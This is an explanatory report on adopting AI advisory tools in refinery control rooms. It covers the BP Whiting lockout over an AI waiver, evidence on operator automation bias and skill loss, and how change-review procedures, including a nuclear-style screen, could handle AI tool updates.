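AI was one of several issues in the dispute, along with pay, seniority, outsourcing and the right to strike. BP wanted the union to waive its bargaining rights over the operational effects of AI and automation, according to Allwork.Space's *BP’s 800-Worker Lockout Tests How Much Power Unions Have* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. In America's Work Force Union Podcast's *USW Local 7-1 President on the BP Whiting Refinery Lockout*, the local's president, Eric Schultz, described a wider waiver that covered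 the introduction of AI as well as systems for tracking employees. The difference could be important, because a union that waived only its right to bargain over effects might still have a say in whether the refinery adopted a tool, but not in what happened to the crew afterwards.

BP rejects the union's description of the company's demands. *Inside the nearly 5-month labor lockout at BP's Whiting refinery* (Ramirez-Franco, 2026) cites a BP spokesperson as saying that the proposals were "not unique or novel" and that other sites had already tried most of them. In a May statement that does not mention AI, BP described its offer as a way to modernise the agreement, with new job structures, more training and simpler work rules.

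The two sides also disagree about how many jobs would go, and the numbers have changed as BP revised its offer:

| When | Who gave the figure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| March, describing the original proposal | BP | 200 union jobs, 100 of which would have become salaried posts |
| March | Union | More than 100 jobs |
| April | BP | About 65 positions affected |
| May | BP | Withdrew a voluntary cut of up to 42 maintenance jobs |
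| May | Union | Dozens of jobs would still go |

The March figures come from *BP locks out more than 800 union workers at Whiting refinery* (Chicago Sun-Times, 2026). The April figure comes from *BP lockout at Indiana refinery stretches into second month* (Jao and Mukherjee, 2026). *BP's Whiting Refinery offers revised proposal to union in ongoing talks* (Menon and Choubey, 2026) reports where both sides stood in May. It is unclear whether the 42 maintenance jobs were among the 65 positions.

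Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a lost job. Schultz told America's Work Force Union Podcast that BP had first proposed to make board operators salaried staff, which would have removed close to 100 jobs from the union. BP dropped the idea. Those jobs are probably the same 100 that BP described as transfers. If so, the union would have lost the jobs, but the control room might have kept the same number of people.

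None of these sources attributes the proposed cuts to AI. Some of the work, including heating, ventilation and scaffolding jobs, would have gone to contractors. The union says all the environmental technicians' work would have gone to them too. BP justifies the cuts by saying the refinery has to be competitive to keep its remaining jobs secure. The union connects the waiver with the job cuts because both were in the same set of proposals, but that is not evidence that a tool had made anyone redundant.

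The published figures are also of little use for judging safety, because they count jobs rather than people on shift. Staffing one console around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and operators need holidays. If all 65 positions had been shift jobs, the refinery would have had about 13 fewer people on shift at any one time, but if they were all daytime maintenance jobs, the control room crew would have been unchanged. A change review would need the number and experience of the people at each console.

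The lockout is itself a large staffing change. On the first day, BP had about 450 employees on site and around 100 contractors supporting them, according to the Chicago Sun-Times. Fairfax lists changes in staff experience and in the use of contractors as possible triggers for a review, so BP would have needed one if the replacement crews required any change to procedures. BP has said it had a continuity plan, which may have included such a review. In Contra Costa County, the ordinance would have explicitly covered temporary staffing for a strike.

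Schultz says the refinery is more than 100 years old and argues that experience matters most when equipment fails. BP says its replacement workforce is highly skilled and runs the plant safely. It also argues that the old arrangement was risky because the union could have gone on strike with only 24 hours' notice. According to Allwork.Space, the refinery has had at least two operational problems since March, and BP says neither was related to the dispute. Two incidents without details are not enough to show who is right.

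Buganski (2026), in *BP Whiting lockout reaches 218 days*, reported on 23 October that the two sides in the dispute would meet the following Monday. A month later the workers were still locked out, and an Indiana judge had ruled for BP in a case about their unemployment benefits. Buganski (2026), in *Locked-out BP workers could owe thousands in unemployment benefits*, reported on 23 November that nearly 700 of them might have to repay money.

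### Should workers have a say in adopting the tool?

The unions' case is partly about jobs and partly about safety, and the safety argument is fairly strong. Operators know which alarms they use, which instruments stick and how often one of them has to leave the console. A review team without them would have to guess. Operators also have a reason to ask what happens after the tool arrives, while the people buying it may not. If a union can bargain over the effects of AI, managers have to discuss a staffing cut with someone who remembers what the refinery promised when it introduced the assistant.

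Companies reply that they need flexibility to stay competitive. Chris DellaFranco, vice president of the Whiting refinery, told Reuters that an uncompetitive refinery would put its own jobs at risk. A company could also argue that bargaining over every software change would delay tools that make the plant safer, such as one that warns of a compressor trip 15 minutes earlier. Unions also have an interest in keeping jobs whether or not they contribute to safety, and managers have an interest in finding that a smaller crew is safe.

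Consultation is a middle course, and the law already requires some of it. OSHA's rule gives employers a duty to consult that a union cannot waive. California goes further by requiring refineries to let affected workers and their representatives take part in assessing organisational changes. In Britain, employers must consult union safety representatives in good time about the health and safety consequences of new technology, including during planning.

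Consultation gives workers much less power than bargaining, since the employer can listen and then go ahead anyway. A waiver like the one BP proposed would keep the duty to consult but remove most of the union's means of insisting on an answer. That makes the written review more important. If the review records that the assistant was approved on the assumption that there would be three board operators, and shows the alarm load for two when the assistant is down, a manager who wants to cut the third operator has to explain in writing why 15 alarms each is acceptable.

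## Do operators keep checking the tool, and keep their own skills?

Even if the refinery keeps all three board operators, their job may change within a year. If the assistant is usually right, they have little reason to check its advice and get little practice at managing without it. This change happens gradually and nobody proposes it, so a procedure that starts from a proposed change will miss it.

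Operators who use an AI tool can develop automation bias, the tendency to rely on the tool instead of looking for evidence themselves. This can lead them to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the tool gave no warning. Their ability to do the job without the tool can also decline, which is called skill loss. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a conference talk about AI in safety and regulatory reviews, Stein (2026) describes the shift towards reliance as gradual and hard to detect from within. Stein also warns that people may treat the absence of a warning from a tool as evidence that nothing is wrong.

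### Why a better tool may get less checking

Suppose an operator gets ten recommendations a shift. If the assistant is wrong one time in ten, the operator will see a mistake on most shifts and has good reason to keep checking. If it is wrong one time in 500, a mistake occurs about every three months, but each check still takes the same effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

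A better tool also gives people less practice. Before ENEOS put an AI model in control of its column, operators adjusted the valves nearly 50 times in a 12-hour shift. It would be worth knowing how well those operators could take over again.

None of this makes a reliable tool a bad choice. The figures below are invented, but they show where the danger lies:

| Situation | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share that operators catch | Wrong recommendations followed |
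|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre tool, careful checking | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Good tool, little checking | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| The good tool after a bad update, still little checking | 100 | 20% | 80 |

The good tool is safer until a bad update. Operators then follow four times as many wrong recommendations as they did with the mediocre tool, because they have stopped expecting mistakes.

Researchers call a version of this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies, which found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people knew less about what was going on and coped worse when the automation failed. They acknowledge that few of the studies involved real operators in complex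 workplaces.

People can also rely on a good tool too little. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people used a diagnostic aid to detect signals. They fell furthest short of the best possible results when the aid was most reliable, because they did not increase their reliance enough to match its quality. This is compatible with automation bias, since someone can ignore a lot of good advice and still occasionally accept bad advice. But the finding means a plant should not simply teach its operators to be more suspicious.

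### Operators in simulated upsets

The experiments closest to a refinery control room used a simulated formaldehyde plant. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 people without AI support to 25 who had it. The AI tool combined a probability model of the plant with reinforcement learning. It identified the fault and recommended a short list of steps.

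The tool made people much faster in the two simpler upsets. When a tank's automatic pressure control failed, they switched to manual control after an average of 107 seconds with the tool, compared with 276 seconds without it. When the tank's main nitrogen supply failed, the averages were 63 seconds with the tool and 267 seconds without it.

During each upset, the researchers also asked questions to test how well people were following the plant. The group with the AI tool scored lower, yet in a questionnaire after each upset, the two groups rated their own awareness about equally. The people with the tool were apparently following the plant less closely without noticing. If so, asking operators whether they still pay attention would be a poor way to check.

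*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 92 people in four groups, with the same simulator and probably some of the same participants. The first group had the full alarm list and paper procedures. The second had a filtered alarm list, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had AI support. Adding the AI again sped up recovery in the simpler upsets. In the hardest one, a cooling fault with a flood of alarms, its only significant effect was that people acknowledged more alarms. Filtering the alarms in that upset meant that fewer people let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. Ordinary alarm management may therefore help more than an AI adviser in the worst upsets.

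These results only partly apply to a refinery. Most participants were students, with an average age of 25 in the larger study, and they used the tool for only minutes. The tool was not a language model. Only the plant's equipment failed in the scenarios, never the tool, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have caught wrong advice.

By contrast, the best-known study of experienced operators found no lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator with a computerised procedure system at several levels of automation. By their measure, operators' awareness improved with more automation. Wickens and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal that the failure tested was in a valve, not in the procedure system. They also noted that there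 were only eight crews in each condition, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. The objection about the valve seems right, and it applies equally to the formaldehyde experiments. It is still not known how experienced board operators respond when the adviser itself is wrong.

### When the advice is wrong

Most experiments that test how people respond to wrong advice were done outside process plants, and their results depend a good deal on who takes part. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials on an identification task, while cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

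*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked medical experts to judge whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold 67 times. In 29 of those cases the switch corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the experts must have followed a larger share of the wrong advice than that. Time pressure did not make them defer to the AI more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

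Average results can hide how poorly people perform when the tool is badly wrong. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged whether patients were heading for an emergency. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60%, but the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%, even when the screen also showed data that did not support the prediction.

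Expertise seems to protect people from automation bias, at least on familiar tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field. Among the nine, the studies with such experts found much less bias. Similarly, MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong AI assistance with skin diseases did not mislead clinicians, while non-experts trusted the AI's explanations whether or not they were correct. But in a July 2026 study that Digital Health Insights summarises, doctors leaned towards the AI even when the results in front of them contradicted it. The disease was fictitious, so their experience was of little use.

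Board operators are experts doing their own job, which suggests they would catch most bad advice about a familiar fault. They may catch less of it in an upset that nobody on the shift has seen before, because that situation is more like the fictitious disease.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments on judging criminal defendants. Wrong AI support did more harm when people saw it before making their own judgement. When the problem is not urgent, the refinery could ask operators for their own diagnosis before the assistant shows its answer.

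### Skill loss after three months

The strongest evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. The tool then switched on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

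The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Something other than AI may still have caused the drop in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might be responsible. This would fit the doctors' detection rate with the AI switched on, which was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although such tools normally raise it. Busier clinics and different patients may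 have lowered the rates both with and without AI, or the doctors may have lost skill and the AI restored only part of it.

A longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched examinations. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. The study covered 53 doctors and was not randomised (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Skill loss is therefore plausible but not established, even in the field with the best data.

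Colonoscopy also gives people more practice than control-room work does. Doctors in both studies kept doing many examinations without AI. With four serious upsets a year and about five people sharing each console, a refinery operator faces fewer than one a year. If the assistant is always on, an operator could go for years without handling a serious upset without its help. The skills needed to handle upsets would fade somewhat even without AI.

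### Giving the hazard a date

A change procedure can set a date to check for gradual reliance. Paragraph (l) of the US rule requires plants to consider the time period of a change, so the refinery could approve the assistant as a temporary change for, say, nine months. It would then have to switch the assistant off unless somebody made the case for keeping it. An earlier check at three months also seems sensible, given how quickly the Polish figures fell. But renewals can become a formality, so the procedure should specify what evidence the reviewers need.

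The evidence has to start before the assistant does. If nobody has measured how operators handle upsets without it, a poor result nine months later could mean that they have lost skill or that they were never very good. The refinery could run the same kinds of simulator drill before start-up (using a trial copy of the assistant where the drill needs one) and at each follow-up review:

| Drill | What it tests | What to record |
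|---|---|---|
| The assistant is off | Skill without the tool | Time to the right action |
| The assistant is on but misses a developing fault | Whether operators still watch the plant | Time until somebody notices |
| The assistant gives wrong advice | Checking | Share of wrong advice rejected |
| The assistant gives right advice | Excessive distrust | Share of right advice rejected |

Recording how long operators take in drills is more informative than recording only whether they pass. Suppose operators take four minutes on average to reach the right action, with a standard deviation of two minutes. The refinery would need about 16 drills before and 16 after, or roughly one per board operator each time, to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-minute slowdown. If it recorded only passes and failures, it would need about 97 drills each time to have the same chance of detecting a fall in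 the pass rate from 90% to 75%.

Operators could also work some ordinary shifts without the assistant. The Decoder reports that, after the Polish study, experts called for regular practice without AI. These shifts are safest on quiet days, but quiet days give little practice with upsets, so the shifts can't replace the simulator.

### Why a falling rejection rate is ambiguous

The cheapest thing to track is how often operators reject the assistant's advice, since the software can log it. Unfortunately, the figure is hard to interpret. Suppose operators reject 20 of 200 recommendations in the first three months, and only 8 of 200 a year later. Two quite different explanations fit:

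| | First three months | A year later, if the tool has improved | A year later, if checking has lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Right ones rejected | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total rejected | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong ones followed | 4 | 1 | 16 |

The log shows the same 4% either way, but in one case operators have followed one wrong recommendation and in the other 16. In general, if *e* is the share of advice that is wrong, *c* the share of wrong advice that operators catch, and *r* the share of right advice that they reject, the rejection rate is

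*R* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

The refinery cannot work out three unknown numbers from a single measured one. A high rejection rate would not be reassuring either. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The refinery also cannot use the rate to learn about problems the assistant missed, because operators had no advice to reject in those cases.

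Trainers can test whether operators check the tool by planting wrong advice in a simulator, because they then know which recommendations are wrong. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), for example, researchers gave clinicians some unsafe recommendations in a realistic simulated ward. One was a large increase in a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The researchers recorded whether the clinicians rejected the advice or asked a senior colleague for help.

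At the refinery, trainers could plant 20 wrong recommendations among 200, spread over all the operators. If operators still catch 80% of wrong advice, they should reject about 16 of the 20, and if they now catch only 20%, they should reject about four. If trainers set the dividing line at 10 rejections, chance would lead them to the wrong conclusion in fewer than one in 300 tests. Detecting a smaller decline, such as from 80% to 60%, would take about 80 planted errors in each test.

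The test probably overstates how well operators check the tool, because people in a simulator expect trouble and check more carefully than they would at four in the morning on a quiet shift. Planting errors less often would be more realistic but would require longer sessions. Trainers should tell operators that some sessions contain bad advice without saying which, and should never introduce bad advice on the running plant.

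Logs from real shifts can partly make up for this. Amazu and colleagues used records of the screens people opened and the alarms they acknowledged, and a plant's control system can store the same kinds of records. The refinery could count how often operators check a second instrument before accepting advice about a level alarm. These records should cover crews, not named individuals, because systems for tracking employees were already part of the dispute at Whiting. If managers set a target for rejections, operators will reject some advice just to meet it.

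If the drills show that checking has lapsed, the refinery could make the check almost effortless, for instance by showing the second level reading next to the advice. This would probably help more than extra training. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest teaching staff to validate AI output with other sensors, including their own senses, but the effect of training may wear off because the assistant will still be right nearly all the time. If operators still miss the planted errors, the refinery should stop counting them as an independent safeguard for those alarms.

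## How well does change review work where it is already required?

The first two views assume that change review works reasonably well for pumps, pipes and control systems. If plants often fail to review ordinary changes, requiring review for more kinds of change may only add to the reviews they miss. The evidence comes from accident records, audits and inspections, which show much more about how change review fails than about how often it fails.

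### Change review in accident records

Estimates of how many accidents involve poor change review vary widely. *Practical experience with Management of Change* (Laughland, 2018) describes a search of eMARS, the European Union's database of major accidents, from 1979 to August 2017. Laughland's consultancy, ABB, tried many search words and read more than 100 entries individually. Only four of 891 reports (0.4%) explicitly linked the accident to change review, and in all four the site had not used a review. Laughland found this low number "somewhat hard to believe" and described the entries as very poor in quality.

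Piong, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident*, got a much higher figure from records that included the same database. They started with more than 1,000 accidents between 1990 and 2015 from American, European, Japanese and German sources, kept the 630 that involved some part of process safety management, and assigned each accident's causes to those parts. Change review ranked sixth, with 149 of 1,633 causes (9.1%), and process hazard analysis ranked first, with 17.7%. They call their method data mining, but they do not say how they settled borderline cases or whether two people coding the same accident would have agreed.

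The 9.1% is a share of causes, although the paper also presents it as a share of accidents. Most of the accidents had several causes. If failures in change review were counted no more than once per accident, they contributed to 149 of the 630 accidents, or 24%. Piong and colleagues also repeat another paper's claim that 80% of large incidents trace back to such failures, which is far above the share in their own data.

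Of the 149 cases, 68 involved planned modifications, such as raising output, and 46 involved urgent changes after a breakdown. The rest were temporary changes (15), administrative changes (12) and organisational changes (8). In the urgent cases, people simplified the risk assessment or skipped the review to get the plant running again. Staff at a refinery that lost its AI supplier overnight would face some of the same pressure. There may be few organisational cases because changes such as staffing cuts rarely cause accidents, or because investigators rarely trace accidents back to them.

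Three other studies ranked the causes of accidents but gave no share for change review. *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021) and *From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) used American incidents. *Why do major chemical accidents still happen in China* (Bai, Qi and colleagues, 2023) used government reports on the worst Chinese accidents.

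| Study | Sample | Coding method | Leading factors | Change review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 79 incidents at chemical companies, from U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports and companies' own files | All contributing factors from a list of 18, ranked with extra weight for severe incidents | Design, preventive maintenance, safeguards | Not in the top nine |
| Al-Douri and colleagues | 81 incidents from 2020 to 2025 that the board summarised but did not fully investigate | A chain of causes for each incident, with one primary factor and any number of secondary ones | Condition of equipment, human and organisational factors | Not among the most frequent |
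| Bai and colleagues | 14 accidents from 2012 to 2022 | A panel of seven put the causes into standard phrases and matched them to 20 elements of process safety | Safety culture, rule-breaking, training | Not among the prominent gaps |

These rankings probably understate the problem. Wang and colleagues built their final ranking from three lists of the top five factors, so a factor that came sixth on every list would have scored nothing. The categories also overlap. Al-Douri and colleagues' "design" category includes hazards introduced by later modifications, so a badly reviewed modification could easily count as a design failure.

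### Why accident counts cannot give a failure rate

Accident records can't show how often change review fails, because they include neither the number of changes that plants reviewed badly or not at all, nor the total number of changes they made. When a review works, there is no accident to record, and most bad reviews probably leave no record either, because the change turns out to be harmless. If two companies each have two accidents after poorly reviewed changes, but one made 2,000 changes and the other 20,000, their accident records look the same, although the first company had ten times as many accidents per change.

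The share of accidents that involve change review also depends on how common other causes are. If plants halved all the other causes in Piong and colleagues' data and reviewed changes as before, change review's share would rise from 9.1% to about 17%.

The accidents that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigates are far from a random sample. American auditors noted that the board received notice of 920 accidents in 2007, 35 of them fatal, and investigated one, according to CHEManager (2014). The board said it lacked the resources to investigate more than a small percentage. The training company Primatech describes an analysis of 68 of the board's investigations in which only about 40% of the incidents happened in processes that OSHA's rule covers. The rule did not require a change review for the others.

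Investigators have also known since Flixborough to look for a change before an accident, and at a busy plant there is nearly always one. With hindsight they can see which question the reviewers should have asked, so an ordinary review looks worse than it would have at the time.

A plant could estimate how often its changes skip review by sampling completed work orders rather than starting from accidents. At a British power station, ABB recommended touring the plant and checking work orders to see whether staff were following the procedure. If an auditor picked completed work orders at random and found 20 that changed something, five of them without a review, the estimated rate of missed reviews would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 49%. This method would miss most silent updates, because nobody at the plant raises a work order for them.

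### Common defects

Inspections give a somewhat fairer picture than accidents. After the Texas City explosion, OSHA ran an inspection programme for American refineries from 2007 to 2011. Laughland reports that 92 of the resulting citations, or 9%, concerned change review. Of these, 39 were for failing to establish or implement a procedure, a category that includes both refineries that had no procedure and refineries that ignored the one they had. The citations also do not show how many changes went unreviewed.

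Some of the failures involved changes that were easy to overlook. OSHA describes a refinery that fitted a bypass around a control valve without a review. Another refinery had six relief systems that were the wrong size, and it put off replacing them without reviewing the delay. A delay does not look like a change because nobody touches any equipment. A plant makes a similar decision when it learns of a fault in its AI assistant but keeps using the assistant until the next release.

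In a 2001 bulletin on two accidents, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had similarly advised plants to review departures from normal operation as well as planned changes. That advice would cover operators who gradually start using an AI assistant for process upsets it was never meant to handle, although someone would have to notice the new use before it could be reviewed.

Laughland also describes audits of five sites: a gas terminal, a refinery, a power station and two chemical plants. The same weaknesses kept appearing, and most have an obvious equivalent for AI tools:

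| Defect | Where auditors or inspectors found it | Possible equivalent for an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do not recognise a change | The audited refinery lacked a comprehensive definition of a change, and the gas terminal had none for organisational changes | Staff treat a new model as routine software maintenance |
| Temporary changes stay in place | OSHA cited excessive time limits, and the audited refinery had no limit | A three-month trial continues because nobody set an end date |
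| Work starts before approval | One chemical plant needed regular checks to stop unapproved changes from going ahead | The supplier turns on a feature while the plant is still testing it |
| Actions stay open | The gas terminal had no system for tracking all actions, and the other chemical plant set no target dates | Reviewers ask for drills without the assistant, but nobody schedules them |

Laughland lists what the auditors recommended, so readers have to infer each defect from its remedy. The five audits cannot show how common the defects are, because the sites had asked for an audit or had an insurer that wanted improvements, and ABB sells this kind of audit. They do show that plants can have trouble with the basic parts of change review that the second view relies on, such as recognising when a change needs review and following up afterwards.

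A plant can also complete the paperwork and still miss the hazard. In 2013, an explosion at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, killed two workers. Heat had reached a reboiler, a vessel that boils liquid for a distillation column, while closed valves isolated it from its pressure relief device. ISHN's *A dozen years of PSM failures led to fatal plant explosion, fire* reports that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found deficiencies in change review, pre-startup review and process hazard analysis. Williams had installed the valves in 2001, so the hazard lasted about 12 years, beyond the five-year interval for revalidating a hazard analysis.

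Adding more forms may not improve change review. Staff told Laughland's auditors that comprehensive procedures were too bureaucratic and required signatures from several departments, when people "just want to get the job done". Laughland suspects that some companies added signatures to compensate for losing experienced staff, and worries that people will bypass a slow system. One remedy is to use a short form for simple changes and a long form for the rest. Tracking also seems to help. One company that monitored uncompleted change reviews reported reducing them from 120 to zero by 2007.

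### Seventy-two reviews a year

AI tools could add a lot of work to a system that already has these problems. Suppose a refinery has 12 AI tools and the supplier of each one releases six updates a year. If reviewing each of those 72 updates takes a total of 20 hours of staff time, the refinery needs 1,440 hours a year, or about four-fifths of one engineer's working time.

OSHA (2023) estimated that paperwork for its whole process safety rule takes 9,049 respondents 2,325,294 hours a year, or about 257 hours each. The figures in a 2026 notice, which the website PolicyRisk summarises, work out at about 253 hours each. The invented refinery would spend nearly six times that on AI updates alone. The comparison is loose, because the official average includes many sites much smaller than a refinery and covers the collection of information, not all the engineering behind it. Another yardstick is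 the time OSHA spent on refinery inspections, which was about 1,000 hours each, compared with 25 for an average inspection, according to an OSHA presentation.

For a large refinery, 1,440 hours is affordable. The difficulty is that much of the work may fall on one or two people who understand both the control system and the AI tools. Suppose the refinery's control-systems engineer has 1,000 hours a year for reviews, already uses 500 of them, and spends five hours on each review. The AI updates would add 72 × 5 = 360 hours, bringing the total to 860. The engineer can still do all the work, but each review will wait much longer. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and the time each takes varies a good deal, the average wait is

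*W* = *s* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *s* is the average time per review and *u* is the share of the available hours in use. At 50% use, a new request waits for five hours of the engineer's review time. At 86%, it waits for about 31. With 20 review hours in a week, the delay grows from just over a day to a week and a half. This affects every change that needs the engineer, including urgent repairs to ordinary equipment, so reviewing AI updates could encourage people to bypass review for something more dangerous.

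The total depends heavily on the figure of 20 hours per review. At five hours each, the reviews would take 360 hours a year, which any refinery could manage. But marking a full regression test of 1,140 answers by hand would take 95 hours on the earlier assumptions. Doing so for all 72 updates would take 6,840 hours a year, the work of nearly four engineers. Updating each tool only once a year would cut the number of reviews from 72 to 12.

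Updates may also arrive together. If five of the 12 tools depend on the same model, its retirement could make all five reviews due within 60 days. The refinery could share some testing between the reviews, but it would still have to check what each tool does with the new model.

### How nuclear plants sort their changes

American nuclear plants make too many changes for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve each one in advance. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets a plant make some of them on its own authority. In outline, engineers sort a proposed change in two steps:

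1. They screen it. They ask whether it would adversely affect a function described in the plant's safety analysis report, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. If it would not, they record the reason and the change needs no further evaluation under the rule.
2. They evaluate any change that fails the screen against eight criteria. One is whether it would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety. Another is whether it could create a malfunction with a different result from any that the plant has already evaluated. If the change meets even one criterion, the plant must get a licence amendment first.

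The screen helps decide whether the NRC has to approve a change. The plant still has to check the engineering under other requirements. A refinery that used a similar screen to skip review altogether would therefore take a bigger risk than a nuclear plant does.

The nuclear screen also depends on the safety analysis report, which describes what the plant's important systems have to do. A refinery's process hazard analysis and process safety information come closest to this, but they may not mention an AI assistant at all. The refinery would first have to write down what it relies on the assistant for. A screen for updates could then ask:

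- Which alarm responses, procedures and crew sizes depend on the tool?
- What has the supplier changed, and does that include the model itself?
- Can the tool now read data or take actions that it could not before?
- Could it fail in a way that the original reviewers did not consider?
- Has its advice changed in any of the safety-related test cases?

The fourth question comes from the nuclear criterion about different results. Suppose the old version of the refinery's assistant gave no advice when two level instruments disagreed, while the new version picks one reading and recommends an action. The new version's failures can now mislead an operator, so it should go to full review even if its average score has improved.

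An answer of "we don't know" has to count as a reason for full review, because otherwise a vague supplier would get easier treatment than an open one. Most model replacements would probably go to full review for that reason, so the screen would save time mainly on smaller updates.

Screening could still save a lot of time. Suppose the refinery spends two hours screening each of the 72 updates and sends 12 to a 20-hour review. That takes 72 × 2 + 12 × 20 = 384 hours, compared with 1,440 for full reviews of all 72. But if six of the updates are harmful and each has a 10% chance of passing the screen, the chance that at least one passes in a year is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The refinery could use some of the saved time to fully review a few randomly chosen updates that had passed. Six of these reviews would bring the total to 504 hours and, over several years, show how often the screen wrongly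 passed an update.

Nuclear plants have also had trouble deciding which changes need outside approval. The owner of the San Onofre plant in California replaced its steam generators in 2010 and 2011 after concluding under the rule that the new design did not need a licence amendment. In January 2012 a tube leaked, inspectors found unexpected wear in many others, and the plant never restarted. A full licence review might not have found the vibration problem that caused the wear, but the case shows that trained engineers can follow a detailed sorting procedure and still let through a change with serious consequences.

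### Using AI to write or check the reviews

AI could reduce the review workload by drafting the hazard list for a change, finding the procedures that need updating, or reading suppliers' release notes and deciding which updates need a full review. AIChE's 2024 article *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety Studies* proposes starting with the revalidation of process hazard analyses. It recommends using rule-based tools first and machine learning later, because most plant data has no labels that a model could learn from.

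That article is a proposal, and there seems to be no published test of how well AI finds hazards in real change reviews. The nearest evidence is the *ChemE-as-Code* experiment, where automated checks caught only the planted faults their rules covered.

A proper test would give the tool old change requests whose hazards engineers had already identified, and count how many of those hazards it missed. Famous accidents such as Flixborough would make poor test cases, because a language model's training data almost certainly includes accounts of them. Plants would need to use their own unpublished cases, including near misses.

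The main danger is that the same error gets past both the tool and whoever checks it. These invented figures show how a better first draft can lead to a worse review:

| Who drafts the hazard list | Who checks it | Hazards the draft misses | Share of those that the check also misses | Hazards missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Second engineer, who makes a separate list first | 20% | 20% | 4% |
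| AI tool | Engineer, who makes a separate list first | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| AI tool | Engineer, who only reads the draft | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| AI tool | Same AI model | 10% | 80% | 8% |

The AI tool's draft misses half as many hazards as the engineer's, but this helps only if the check is independent. An engineer who reads a fluent, well-organised draft will tend to check the hazards it lists and overlook the ones it omits. Having the engineer list hazards before reading the draft takes longer, so managers who adopt the tool to save time will be tempted to skip that step.

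Using the same model to check its own work is worse still, because it is likely to miss the same problems both times. A similar problem arises if the refinery's assistant and its reviewing tool run on the same underlying model. An update that made the model rely too heavily on a single level transmitter could make the assistant's advice worse and the reviewing tool less likely to flag it. The refinery could use a different developer's model for reviews, although two models trained on much the same text may still share some errors. It should also keep the reviewing tool on its register of AI components, since an unannounced update to it could affect every later review.

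AI is safer to use for finding changes that people forgot to review. A tool could read each week's work orders and supplier notices, compare them with the change forms, and list any that seem to be missing a review. An engineer would lose a few minutes if the tool wrongly flagged a replacement in kind, and a missed change would leave the plant no worse off than before, as long as staff do not start relying on the tool to notice changes.
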